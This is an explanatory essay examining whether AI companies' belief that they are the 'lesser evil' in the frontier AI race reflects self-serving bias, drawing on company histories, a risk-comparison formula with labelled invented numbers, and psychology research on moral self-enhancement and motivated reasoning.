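# Self-serving bias in an AI developer's belief that it is the lesser evil

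## The argument that a more responsible developer should stay in the race

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn that the technology could end in catastrophe for human civilization. One reason their leaders give for building it anyway is that someone else will build it if they don't, and would take less care, so the world is better off with a careful developer near the front. This is the lesser-evil claim, that a developer does less harm by taking part in a dangerous race than by leaving it to others.

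The claim could well be true, but the people who make it gain money, standing and absorbing work if they act on it. Self-serving bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge facts or fairness in favour of oneself or one's side, and a company's comparison of itself with its competitors is an obvious place to look for it. The main developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; xAI, which makes Grok and now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX; Google DeepMind; and Meta.

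### Founding the safer rival

In the spring of 2015, before OpenAI existed, its future founders were worried about Google, which had bought the AI research company DeepMind the year before. On 25 May Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. In the email, printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman said he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would "be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would receive "startup-like compensation". Musk thought this "worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware, and by December the two had announced OpenAI.

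That email already contains two of the lesser-evil claim's three premises, that someone will build the technology and that it should not be Google. The third, that Altman's group would do better, rested on how the group planned to organize itself. In a November email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Musk's reasons were more personal. He feared that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as smart as a human). Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that he testified at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI that Google's co-founder Larry Page had dismissed his worries about safety and called him a "speciesist". He told the jury that this quarrel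 convinced him the world needed a separate, safety-minded nonprofit.

OpenAI took Google's place in the argument in 2021, when seven of its former employees founded Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports from several former employees that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some of her sources also mention personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. On the day he launched xAI in July 2023, Musk said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego). He also called xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, also left and named his next company Safe Superintelligence.

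Worry about one developer has thus led to the creation of at least four more. Musk himself has come to see this as a drawback. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google, and that his move, along with Anthropic's later split from OpenAI, had ended up speeding the race (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). Musk had sued OpenAI and competes with it, so he has his own reasons to express regret publicly. But he is also criticizing his own decision, which makes his remarks somewhat more credible than an attack on a rival would be. They do not settle whether founding OpenAI was a mistake, because a Google without challengers might have moved more slowly or might simply have won.

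The rival described as worse has also changed. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, emphasizes that AI researchers now answer that China would otherwise get there first, which is not what they said when OpenAI began. Altman's 2015 email, which treated Google as the developer to beat, fits this observation. People who had settled on their conclusion first would be expected to keep it while their supporting reason changed. But the reason could also have changed because the competition really did change over those eleven years, and the sequence of statements isn't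 enough to determine which explanation is right.

### The claim at its strongest

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the case for a cautious company at the front. It argues from the needs of safety research and does not say outright that other developers are worse. Some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems of near-human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models are very dangerous, someone will need to demonstrate it on large models. A group that refuses to build them will therefore study the wrong thing. Anthropic sees its job as collecting the evidence and warning others in what the essay calls pessimistic scenarios, where making such systems safe proves close to impossible.

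The second argument is that a responsible developer can set an example. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful company can also succeed commercially, and competitors then have to match its care. Together, the two arguments make the case for staying quite hard to dismiss. The developer only has to be safer than whoever would take its place, even if it is not safe. It does not have to finish first, as long as its methods and standards spread to the company that does. Leaving is also hard to undo, because a company that gives up its models and staff cannot easily return, while one that stays can still stop later.

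Anthropic acknowledges the main cost in the essay, writing that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It described two precautions: it generally did not publish work that makes models more capable, and it used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before offering Claude to the public. In *Anthropic*, a set of published notes on the essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it did not discuss the incentives acting on founders, funders and employees, or how Anthropic's actions would affect other developers. The second objection goes a little too far, given the passage on acceleration, though Anthropic did not estimate the size of the effect. The first seems right. Anthropic does write "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but only about its forecast of rapid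 progress. It never applies the same doubt to its belief that it is the sort of organization that ought to be at the frontier.

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, makes this argument in a legal filing. It defines developing AI "for the benefit of humanity" as the firm's "Company Purpose", a term the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 times in 318 pages. It also warns that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". That condition allows a comparison between developers, because it leaves room for a responsible one, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reads the filing as suggesting that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with the danger. On his blog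 thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz highlighted the company's position that it will not slow the pace of development unilaterally, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. In other words, the company thinks that stepping back alone would achieve little.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls Anthropic's position a paradox. Anthropic holds that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, and also that more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways. Both can be true, just as surgeons cut people to heal them. But then the developer adds more to the danger as it does more of the work meant to reduce it, so the argument for staying in the race depends on how large each effect is.

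Musk has at times made the comparative claim as well. In a deposition of September 2025, he suggested that xAI does better than OpenAI at putting users' safety first, as The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* reported. More often he has argued only that AI will be built with or without him. In June 2025 he said that AI is "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that one can be sad about the acceleration of AI "or join the club", as quoted in MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*. A month later, according to Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, he told employees that AI will inevitably escape human control and that his company must therefore build it before others do. Landymore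 is openly hostile and relies on a report in *The Information*, so the wording deserves some caution. But Landymore is right that this reasoning, unlike Anthropic's, includes no claim that the speaker's own company would be safer. It is the replacement excuse, which defends a harmful act by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will".

### The condition for staying

Whether staying does less harm depends on five quantities. Own risk is the chance of catastrophe if this developer leads, before counting any risk its taking part adds by speeding up the race. Race cost is that added risk. Replacement probability is the chance that a competitor would fill the place of a developer that stopped, and rival risk is the chance of catastrophe if a competitor leads instead. Finally there is the risk that remains if nobody fills the place. Staying is the lesser evil when:

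own risk + race cost < (replacement probability × rival risk) + (1 − replacement probability) × risk if nobody fills the place

The left side is the danger if the developer stays, and the right side is the average danger across the two things that could happen if it leaves.

In this invented example, none of the numbers is an estimate for any real company. If the developer stays, its own risk is 14% and its participation in the race adds 2 percentage points, for a total of 16%. If it leaves, there is an 80% chance that a rival takes its place. The risk is 20% if that happens and 5% if the place stays unfilled, so leaving gives a risk of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17%. Staying carries one percentage point less risk, so the developer should stay. The following comparisons change one input at a time and keep the others at these values.

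| Input changed | Risk if it stays | Risk if it leaves | Lesser evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 17% | Stay |
| Own risk 17%, not 14% | 19% | 17% | Leave |
| Replacement probability 0.6, not 0.8 | 16% | 14% | Leave |
| Rival risk 17%, not 20% | 16% | 14.6% | Leave |

Each change reverses the answer, and smaller changes would have reversed it too. The break-even points are 15% for the developer's own risk, 3% for the race cost, about 0.73 for the replacement probability and 18.75% for the rival's risk. This developer must be at least a quarter less dangerous than its rival to break even, because its lower risk has to offset both the race cost and the chance that nobody would have replaced it.

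Small errors that lean the same way also add up. Suppose the developer's own risk is really 14.5%, the added risk from racing is 2.3%, the probability of replacement is 0.77 and the rival's risk is 19.5%. Correcting any one of the original estimates alone would not change the answer. Correcting all four puts the risk at 16.8% if the developer stays and about 16.2% if it leaves. A developer could therefore reach the wrong decision by favoring itself slightly in every estimate, even if no critic would bother to dispute any single one.

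By the same condition, certainty that others will carry on does not justify staying unless the developer is also safer than they are. If the replacement probability is 1, as "it's happening whether I do it or not" implies, and the developer is exactly as dangerous as its rival, then leaving carries the rival's risk, and staying carries the same risk plus the risk added by racing. Staying is therefore worse whenever racing adds any risk.

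The condition favors the developer by assuming that it will lead the race if it stays. Suppose the developer in the example has only an even chance of leading and the rival leads otherwise. Staying then carries a risk of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 20 + 2 = 19%, which is worse than leaving. The developer would need a chance of leading above five in six for staying to be the better choice. A "race to the top" could also justify staying, but with an even chance of leading, the developer's example would have to reduce its rival's risk from 20% to below 16%. That could happen, but it is a claim about how competitors respond and needs its own evidence.

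The example assumes a narrow margin. If a rival were ten times as dangerous and certain to step in, no plausible amount of bias would change the verdict. Nobody has measured the real margins, and the figures that developers have given in public are very loose. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Amodei's estimate that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization is between 10 and 25 percent, and an interview in which Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Both men were talking about AI in general, not their own companies. Much of their uncertainty is presumably about how hard the technical problem is, which affects the risk from every developer and might not change how they rank. Even so, people whose estimates of the overall danger span 15 percentage points or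 more are unlikely to know the difference between two companies to within one or two points.

### Bias, lying and error

Motivated reasoning is searching for and weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The standard account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda argued that people try to justify the conclusion they want in a way that would satisfy a neutral observer, and drop it if they can't. Their motive affects which memories come to mind, which studies they reread, and which rules of inference seem to fit. In one of her own experiments, which she describes in the paper, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was seriously dangerous to women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy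 and light coffee drinkers did not differ in this way.

When evidence is plentiful, people have little room to believe what they wish. But an AI developer deciding whether to stay in the race must estimate how much risk its rivals pose and how likely they are to take its place if it leaves. Both estimates concern future events inside other organizations, so a capable person can make a respectable case for a wide range of values.

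A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's private interest could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it actually does. Musk had such a conflict when he praised Amodei in the July interview as a principled man who is really worried about the future of AI. Praise from a competitor would normally count for more than a company's praise of itself. But between May and October 2026, according to the *Hindustan Times*, Anthropic finalised agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from Musk's company. Musk also has a long feud with Altman, whose company Amodei left. Neither fact shows that Musk was insincere or wrong about Amodei, but both are relevant to how much weight his praise deserves.

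A claim is a lie only if the speaker doesn't believe it, and private records are the best evidence of what a speaker believes. The 2015 email is evidence that the lesser-evil claim did not begin as public relations, since Altman made it privately and before there was a company to defend. The email is not conclusive, because he was pitching a project to a potential backer. Musk's motives are harder to judge. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He said in his deposition that he had signed because "it seemed like a good idea" and not because he was about to compete. The letter doesn't show whether he was telling the truth, hiding a commercial aim, or unusually persuaded by the case for a pause at a time when a pause would have helped him.

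A developer that is honestly mistaken is as likely to overestimate its own danger as to underestimate it, while a self-serving developer errs predictably in its own favor. It underestimates the risk from its own work and the harm of racing, and it overestimates the danger from rivals and the chance that another developer would take its place if it left. One wrong estimate is therefore weak evidence of bias. Showing bias requires a series of estimates, or a comparison like Kunda's, in which people with and without a stake judge the same evidence.

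A developer's self-interest does not refute its claim to be the lesser evil. Even if its staff would become rich by staying in the race, that would not change how much risk the developer or its rivals pose. It would, however, make the developer's word weaker evidence. If a company would call itself safer whether or not it was, outsiders learn little from hearing it say so. Arguments that outsiders can check, such as the argument that some safety methods work only on large models, are unaffected.

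The same rule applies to developers and their critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed", which is the opposite of the lesser-evil claim. Adler has interests too, since he used to work for a competitor and co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Those interests don't refute his view any more than Anthropic's interests refute its own.

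The distinction between lying and bias matters most when choosing a remedy. A penalty for false statements may deter a liar, but it has no effect on someone who has sincerely, and a little too easily, concluded that he is the safest person to develop AI.

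## Why most people think they are more moral than others, and what that belief is worth as evidence

Most people rate their own abilities and character above those of an average peer, even when they have no company to defend. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 124 published articles covering 291 separate samples and more than 950,000 people. On average, people placed themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their peers, a large effect by the usual conventions. If such ratings followed a bell curve, about 78% of people would rate themselves above average.

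The tendency to rate oneself above average was stronger for personality traits (an effect size of 0.89) than for abilities (0.51). In seven samples that covered both easy and hard abilities, people rated themselves below average at the hard ones. This matters for AI developers because "we are the responsible ones" can be a claim about skill or about character. Staff may well be modest about their ability to make a powerful AI system safe, which is a very hard technical skill, but taking danger seriously is a matter of character, and few people are modest about that. The founding stories of OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly about character.

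The belief also seems to be sincere. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought they were above average were willing to bet money on it. Journals' preference for striking results may have inflated the pooled figure a little, but it fell only to 0.50 even under the team's most pessimistic assumption about missing studies.

### Predicted and actual generosity

People who rate themselves as more moral than others may think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, tried to find out which by comparing people's predictions with what people then did. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports the results of those studies and of a later one by Dunning and Balcetis. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which appears in the table, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate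 than if both betray.

| Behavior | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help pick up the puzzle, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

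People overestimated themselves by 23 to 67 percentage points. They overestimated others too, by 3 to 27 points, so they were hardly cynical about their peers. Most of the error was in what they expected of themselves. If AI developers make the same mistake, it will show up mainly as too low an estimate of their own risk, and much less as too high an estimate of the rival's. (Developers may also misjudge their rivals' motives, but for other reasons.)

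The puzzle experiment suggests how people make this mistake. In a group, people hesitate because everyone else is hesitating. Participants understood this about other students and predicted that being in a group would reduce helping by 22 points, close to the actual drop of 27. They predicted no drop for themselves. Dunning uses the term "misguided exceptionalism" for this tendency to see others as subject to circumstances and oneself as governed by one's own intentions.

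A developer that expects to hold back a dangerous model while a competitor prepares to release a similar one is making the same kind of prediction. It may have good intentions, but presumably the students who planned to help did too. Dunning advises people to predict their own conduct from what others do in the same situation. A developer following this advice would look at how other companies have behaved when safety meant losing a lead, and assume it would do about the same unless it could point to something that would make it act differently.

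Choices about daffodils and puzzle pieces are very different from decisions about frontier AI, so we can't use the size of these errors to estimate the size of a developer's. The pattern also varies by culture. When researchers asked children at a summer school on Mallorca to donate candy, those from more individualist countries such as Britain gave much less than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave as much as they had predicted. Zell and colleagues likewise found a much smaller better-than-average effect among East Asians than among people from countries such as the United States and Britain (0.40 against 0.98). But the difference disappeared for traits that collectivist cultures prize, such as loyalty and cooperativeness, so we shouldn't assume that a developer in Beijing would be free of the bias.

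### How much of the gap is justified

Some of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others is reasonable. People know a lot about themselves but very little about the average stranger, so they should rate the stranger more cautiously, nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, measured how much of the gap this difference in knowledge justifies. They asked people recruited online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, ten each for morality, agency (roughly, competence and drive) and sociability, and to rate how desirable each trait was. The main analysis covered 270 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' mean rating for trustworthiness was 6.10 for themselves and 4.30 for the average person.

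Tappin and McKay first found that for each extra point of desirability in a moral trait, people's ratings of themselves rose by 0.76 and their ratings of the average person by only 0.21. The difference between these increases, 0.54 when calculated from the unrounded figures, is the moral superiority to be explained.

Tappin and McKay then measured how closely each person's self-description matched the average self-description. For moral traits the figure was high, at 0.85, because nearly everyone claims to be honest and fair. A person's self-description is therefore a good guide to how others describe themselves, and she should rate the average person almost as favorably as she rates herself. People's actual ratings of the average person had a slope of 0.21, so a consistent self-rating would have a slope of about 0.21 ÷ 0.85 = 0.25. Caution about strangers thus justifies only 0.04 of the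 gap, and Tappin and McKay call the other 0.50 irrational.

The same calculation shows that people did not, on average, inflate their own sociability. People's descriptions of their own sociability vary much more (0.52), so a person's own case is a poorer guide to others. A consistent slope would be 0.30 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.57, and the actual slope was 0.56. By this measure, 90% of participants inflated their moral qualities, while 50% inflated their sociability.

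"Irrational" here has a narrow meaning. Tappin and McKay compared people's self-ratings with other people's self-ratings and did not observe anyone's conduct. An exceptionally moral person who rated herself as highly as others rate themselves would still fall among the 90%. The method can therefore show that a population is too sure of its moral superiority without identifying which members are right.

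Tappin and McKay also mention a possible defense. Trusting a crook usually does more harm than distrusting an honest person, so it may be prudent to assume only modest morality in strangers. A developer could sensibly take the same precaution with its competitors. But a precautionary estimate of the risk from rivals is deliberately too high. If the developer compares it with a best guess about its own risk, it favors itself before looking at any evidence, so a fair comparison would require it to be just as suspicious of itself.

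### "Less evil than you"

To claim that it is the lesser evil, a developer only has to believe that it is less bad than its likely replacement. Klein and Epley (2016), in *Maybe holier, but definitely less evil, than you*, argued that people hold this kind of belief more reliably than the belief that they are especially virtuous. Earlier research had not clearly separated the two beliefs. Chicago Booth's *"Holier than thou" or less evil than you?* describes a survey in which the vast majority of respondents thought they were more likely to go to heaven than Mother Teresa. They may have thought they had done more good than she had, or only that they had done less wrong.

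Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes follow-up experiments by the same two researchers, in which participants were slower to infer bad character from their own unethical behavior than from other people's. They also expected to feel worse than others would after doing wrong, and thought themselves less capable of extreme wrongdoing. Booth's explanation is that people judge themselves by their good intentions and others by their actions. Similarly, an AI company's staff know why they shortened a round of safety testing, and may have had a decent reason, but when a competitor does the same, they see only the shortened testing.

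The evidence that "less evil" is the stronger belief is mixed. In 36 samples that allowed a direct comparison, Zell and colleagues found a larger effect for positive traits (0.92) than for negative ones (0.62). Those samples covered all kinds of traits, including intelligence, so they don't directly contradict a finding about moral behavior. Tappin and McKay's averages for moral traits are almost equal. People rated themselves 1.48 points better than the average person on the five good traits, such as honesty, and 1.43 points better on the five bad ones, such as deceptiveness.

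Which belief is stronger matters little to the lesser-evil claim, because people readily think they are less bad than others either way. A developer therefore doesn't become more credible by claiming to be only the lesser evil.

### The bias blind spot

Reading this research may not be enough for an AI company's staff to correct for the bias. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports a similar test. The researchers asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six qualities, including objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. On the next page, the researchers told them that 70 to 80% of people do this and asked how an accurate, objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Another 63% said their ratings were accurate, and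 13% said they had been too modest.

Some of the 63% were surely right, since many Stanford students are above the Stanford average. But most of the students decided that this error applied to other people, even though they had just learned that most people make it and had every encouragement to admit it.

The blind spot also has limits. Pronin and colleagues asked students to rate susceptibility to eight biases on a 9-point scale. One class rated themselves at 5.31 and the average American at 6.75. A class the following year compared themselves with their classmates, and the gap was smaller, at 5.05 against 5.85. People thought they were at least as prone as their peers to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. They eventually notice those faults in themselves, as when someone who promises a manuscript by October is still writing it in late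 November.

AI developers rarely get that kind of correction on whether they are the lesser evil. A company that underestimates how much it adds to the risk of catastrophe may see no sign of its mistake for years. If the catastrophe came, it would be too late to learn from the mistake.

In a third experiment, Pronin and colleagues gave 20 pairs of students a made-up test of "social intelligence" and randomly assigned one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid, by 4.53 to 2.13 on a 7-point scale. Students in these pairs then said the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30) more than their own (3.57). When the researchers asked instead about a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence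 than the one with 91 students.

In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2007) later proposed a reason for the blind spot. People look inward to find out whether they are biased, even though bias mostly works without their noticing. When they find nothing, they conclude that they see things as they are and that anyone who disagrees must be biased. A researcher at an AI company who examines her conscience may find a real and deep concern for humanity. That reflects well on her motives, but it doesn't show whether she has estimated her employer's risk correctly.

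### From individuals to companies

None of these experiments had employees compare their employer's safety with that of its competitors. The participants judged themselves, often against a vague "average person", and most of the samples that Zell and colleagues pooled were college students. An AI developer has named competitors, written policies and boards that can question it. The smaller gap when students compared themselves with classmates suggests that a concrete comparison reduces the bias. Medical Xpress' *Who is the fairest of them all* (2016) reported that the Royal Holloway laboratory behind the moral-superiority study was still investigating how the illusion appears in groups.

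There is some direct evidence that people favor their own side as well as themselves. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, offered football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Some fans predicted a game involving their favorite team, and others predicted a game between two teams they didn't care about. Even when offered $50, fans of a team were much more likely than neutral fans to pick it. A fan has no control over the result and gains nothing by fooling himself, so loyalty alone seems to be enough to bias a prediction. Like Kunda's caffeine study, the experiment compared people with and without a stake in the conclusion.

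The individual results could understate the problem in companies, because "responsible" is open to interpretation. Zell and colleagues note in their review that people favor themselves more on qualities that are vague or that nobody can check. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, found that people adopt definitions of success that suit their own strengths when their self-esteem is under pressure. One developer might define responsibility as doing the most safety research, another as opening its models to outside scrutiny, and a third as refusing to build certain products. Each could correctly rank itself first by its own definition. But the condition for staying in the race depends only on the chance of catastrophe, and they can't all rank first on that.

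So staff at most AI developers probably believe that their employer is one of the more responsible ones, but we can't reasonably put a number on how strongly they believe it. The next calculation therefore uses invented numbers.

### How much the claim should move an outsider

Suppose exactly one of five developers is the most responsible, and an outsider has no idea which, so the outsider gives each a 20% chance. The staff of the most responsible developer have a 95% chance of saying that theirs is the most responsible, and the staff of each other developer have an 80% chance of saying the same of their own. The outsider now hears the staff of one developer make this claim.

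There are two ways this could have happened. The developer could be the most responsible and its staff say so, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. Or it could be one of the other four and its staff say so anyway, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. (The first 0.80 is the chance that the developer isn't the best, and the second is how often staff at such a developer make the claim.) The chance that the claim is true is then:

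0.19 / (0.19 + 0.64) ≈ 23%

Hearing the claim raises the chance from 20% to about 23%. If the outsider then hears the staff of all five developers make the same claim, the claims cancel out and each developer's chance returns to 20%.

What matters is how often people make the claim when it is false. These figures keep the 0.95 and change only that:

| How often staff elsewhere make the claim | Chance that it is true, once made |
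|---|---|
| 95% | 20% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 54% |

The 80% figure is invented, but research on individuals helps show whether it is plausible. In the Stanford experiment, 87% of students rated themselves above average, and the pooled effect would put the figure near 78%. Claiming to be the best of five is bolder than claiming to be above average, so the true figure could be much lower. Even at 50%, though, such a claim would more likely be false than true.

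The example may be slightly generous to developers, since it assumes that the better one's staff are at least a little more likely to make the claim. Tappin and McKay, in *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, examined whether people who feel morally superior behave better in games played for money. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* reports that they found no link between feeling superior and either trusting others or being trustworthy. It also cites studies in which people behaved better after an experimenter had made them feel superior. The games are more relevant to an outsider judging a company's self-praise, because they test whether people who already feel superior behave better, rather than what happens when someone induces the feeling. If such people behave no better than others, the two probabilities in the example are equal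 and the claim is worth nothing as evidence. People judge their abilities a little more accurately, and Zell and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.29 between self-assessments and measured performance.

Suppose the outsider relies on an outside test instead of what staff say. The most responsible developer passes with probability 0.7, and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a developer passes, the chance that it is the most responsible rises from 20% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08), or about 64%. If it fails, the chance drops to about 8%. The most responsible developer fails the test 30% of the time, but the test is still much more useful than the staff's claim because the others seldom pass. For the claim to be as strong evidence as a pass, staff at the other developers would have to make it less than 14% of the time.

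If 20 employees each said that their company was the most responsible, the chance that they were right might be little higher than the original 23%. They work in the same place, have heard the same arguments and chose to join the same company, so much of what the second employee says was predictable from the first. An outsider who treated each statement as separate evidence, with the same probabilities as before, would wrongly raise the chance to about 89%.

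### Insiders, critics and evaluators

The best reason to give employees' word any weight is that they know things outsiders don't. They have seen unpublished test results, and they may have watched their leaders delay a profitable product. But the claim that their company is the lesser evil is a comparison, and most of them have seen inside only one of the companies. Moore and Small (2007) found that people place themselves further above average on easy tasks, and further below it on hard ones, when they have accurate information about their own performance. Accurate information about other people's performance reduces both errors. Employees have a lot of information about their own company but little about its competitors.

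Inside knowledge also helps less with prediction than one might expect. In one of Dunning's voting studies, students who knew five facts about another person's view of an election were about as accurate as that person in predicting whether the person would vote (the correlations with actual voting were 0.48 and 0.51). Supervisors and peers predicted surgical residents' final exam results better than the residents did. Dunning told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that people hold inflated views of themselves "from the office cubicle to the executive boardroom", and that colleagues often judge them more accurately. He makes an exception for private doubt and anxiety, which people know about in themselves but can't see in others. So insiders' misgivings may be the most useful thing they can reveal.

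Private information changes the result of the calculation only if it stops staff at the less responsible developers from making the claim. If what they have seen also makes them confident, the 0.80 and the 23% stay the same. A company with good private evidence can show it to someone outside, keeping secret only what it must. This is better than vouching for itself, because the evidence then works more like the test.

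One of the five developers really is the most responsible, so one group of staff is right. Zell and colleagues make the same point with the tennis champion Serena Williams, who would be correct to think herself more athletic than average. But Williams could judge by her match results. Staff at the best developer and staff at the worst can be equally convinced, so neither group can tell from its conviction which it is. An employee who wants to know whether she works for the most responsible developer should therefore start with a probability of 20%, as an outsider would, and let her own certainty move it only slightly. Any larger change has to come from evidence that she would not expect to find at the other four.

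Even if her company is the most responsible of the five, the difference may be too small to justify staying in the race.

The same arithmetic applies to critics. Suppose a critic would call a particular developer the most dangerous of the five with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.7 if it were false. Hearing him say so raises the chance that it is true from 20% to about 24%. A former employee may be justifying a decision to leave, a rival has customers to win, and a campaigner may have built a career on the danger. Pronin and colleagues' participants were often right that their partner was biased, but wrong to think they were unbiased themselves. Critics who are quick to detect self-interest at an AI company could easily be making the same mistake.

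Developers are also tempted to dismiss all criticism as sour grapes. In the experiment with the made-up test, students who had "succeeded" thought the score influenced their failed partner's opinion more than their own (5.00 against 3.67). Students who had "failed" saw hardly any difference (3.60 against 3.40). With only 15 pairs, this is only a hint, but a leading AI company is in much the same position as the successful students when it hears complaints from people who left or from competitors that are behind.

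Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, whoever makes them. In the invented example, staff at the best developer fail to claim that their company is the most responsible only 5% of the time, and staff elsewhere 20% of the time. If a company's staff don't make the claim, the chance that it is the most responsible falls from 20% to about 6%, a bigger change than the claim itself produces. In practice, staff may stay silent for other reasons, such as legal advice. But an employee who volunteers that a competitor is more careful, or a critic who concedes that a developer he dislikes has done something well, gives evidence that we would not expect bias to produce.

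An evaluator can be biased too, especially if the company it tests is also its customer. Suppose the outside test becomes easier, so that the less responsible developers pass 60% of the time and the most responsible one still passes 70% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the company is the most responsible developer to about 23%, the same as the company's own claim did.

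## How a financial stake changes what people believe

Only loyalty could mislead the football fans who picked their own team. Many people who work for an AI developer also own part of it, and their shares are worth most if it stays in the race and does well. This stake may affect their private judgement as well as what they say in public. In experiments with litigants, auditors and expert witnesses, people who took a side soon came to believe its case, even when accuracy paid better. The experiments provide much less evidence about how much of this comes from money and how much from simply having a side.

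### From a stake to a belief

A financial stake can influence a conclusion before anyone weighs the evidence, because people choose which evidence to look at. When teachers' unions and school boards negotiate pay, each side cites pay in comparable districts. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a survey in which Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked negotiators in Pennsylvania which districts they considered comparable. The unions listed better-paid districts than the boards did. The lists could differ this way without anyone misstating a salary, though some negotiators may have answered strategically.

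An AI developer has the same freedom when it chooses a rival to compare itself with. It will look best beside the least careful company in the industry. But the relevant risk is the one posed by the company that would take its place, which may be a different one.

People also examine unwelcome evidence more strictly. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) had students test their saliva with a strip of paper that they were told would reveal an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and retested more often, than students who thought it meant good news.

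Repeating a surprising test is sensible. The trouble comes from repeating only the unwelcome ones, because good news then ends the search and bad news prolongs it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether it is safer than its likeliest replacement, and the chance is 50% to begin with. An honest review finds in its favor 70% of the time if it is safer and 30% of the time if it isn't. The developer stops at the first favorable review and otherwise orders another, up to some limit. Outsiders see only the last one. (The numbers are invented, and the reviews are independent of each other.)

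| Most reviews it will order | Favorable result if it is safer | Favorable result if it isn't | Chance it is safer, given a favorable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 64% |
| 3 | 97% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 55% |

With a limit of five reviews, the favorable review provides almost no evidence, even though no reviewer has lied and the developer may have had a decent technical reason for each extra review.

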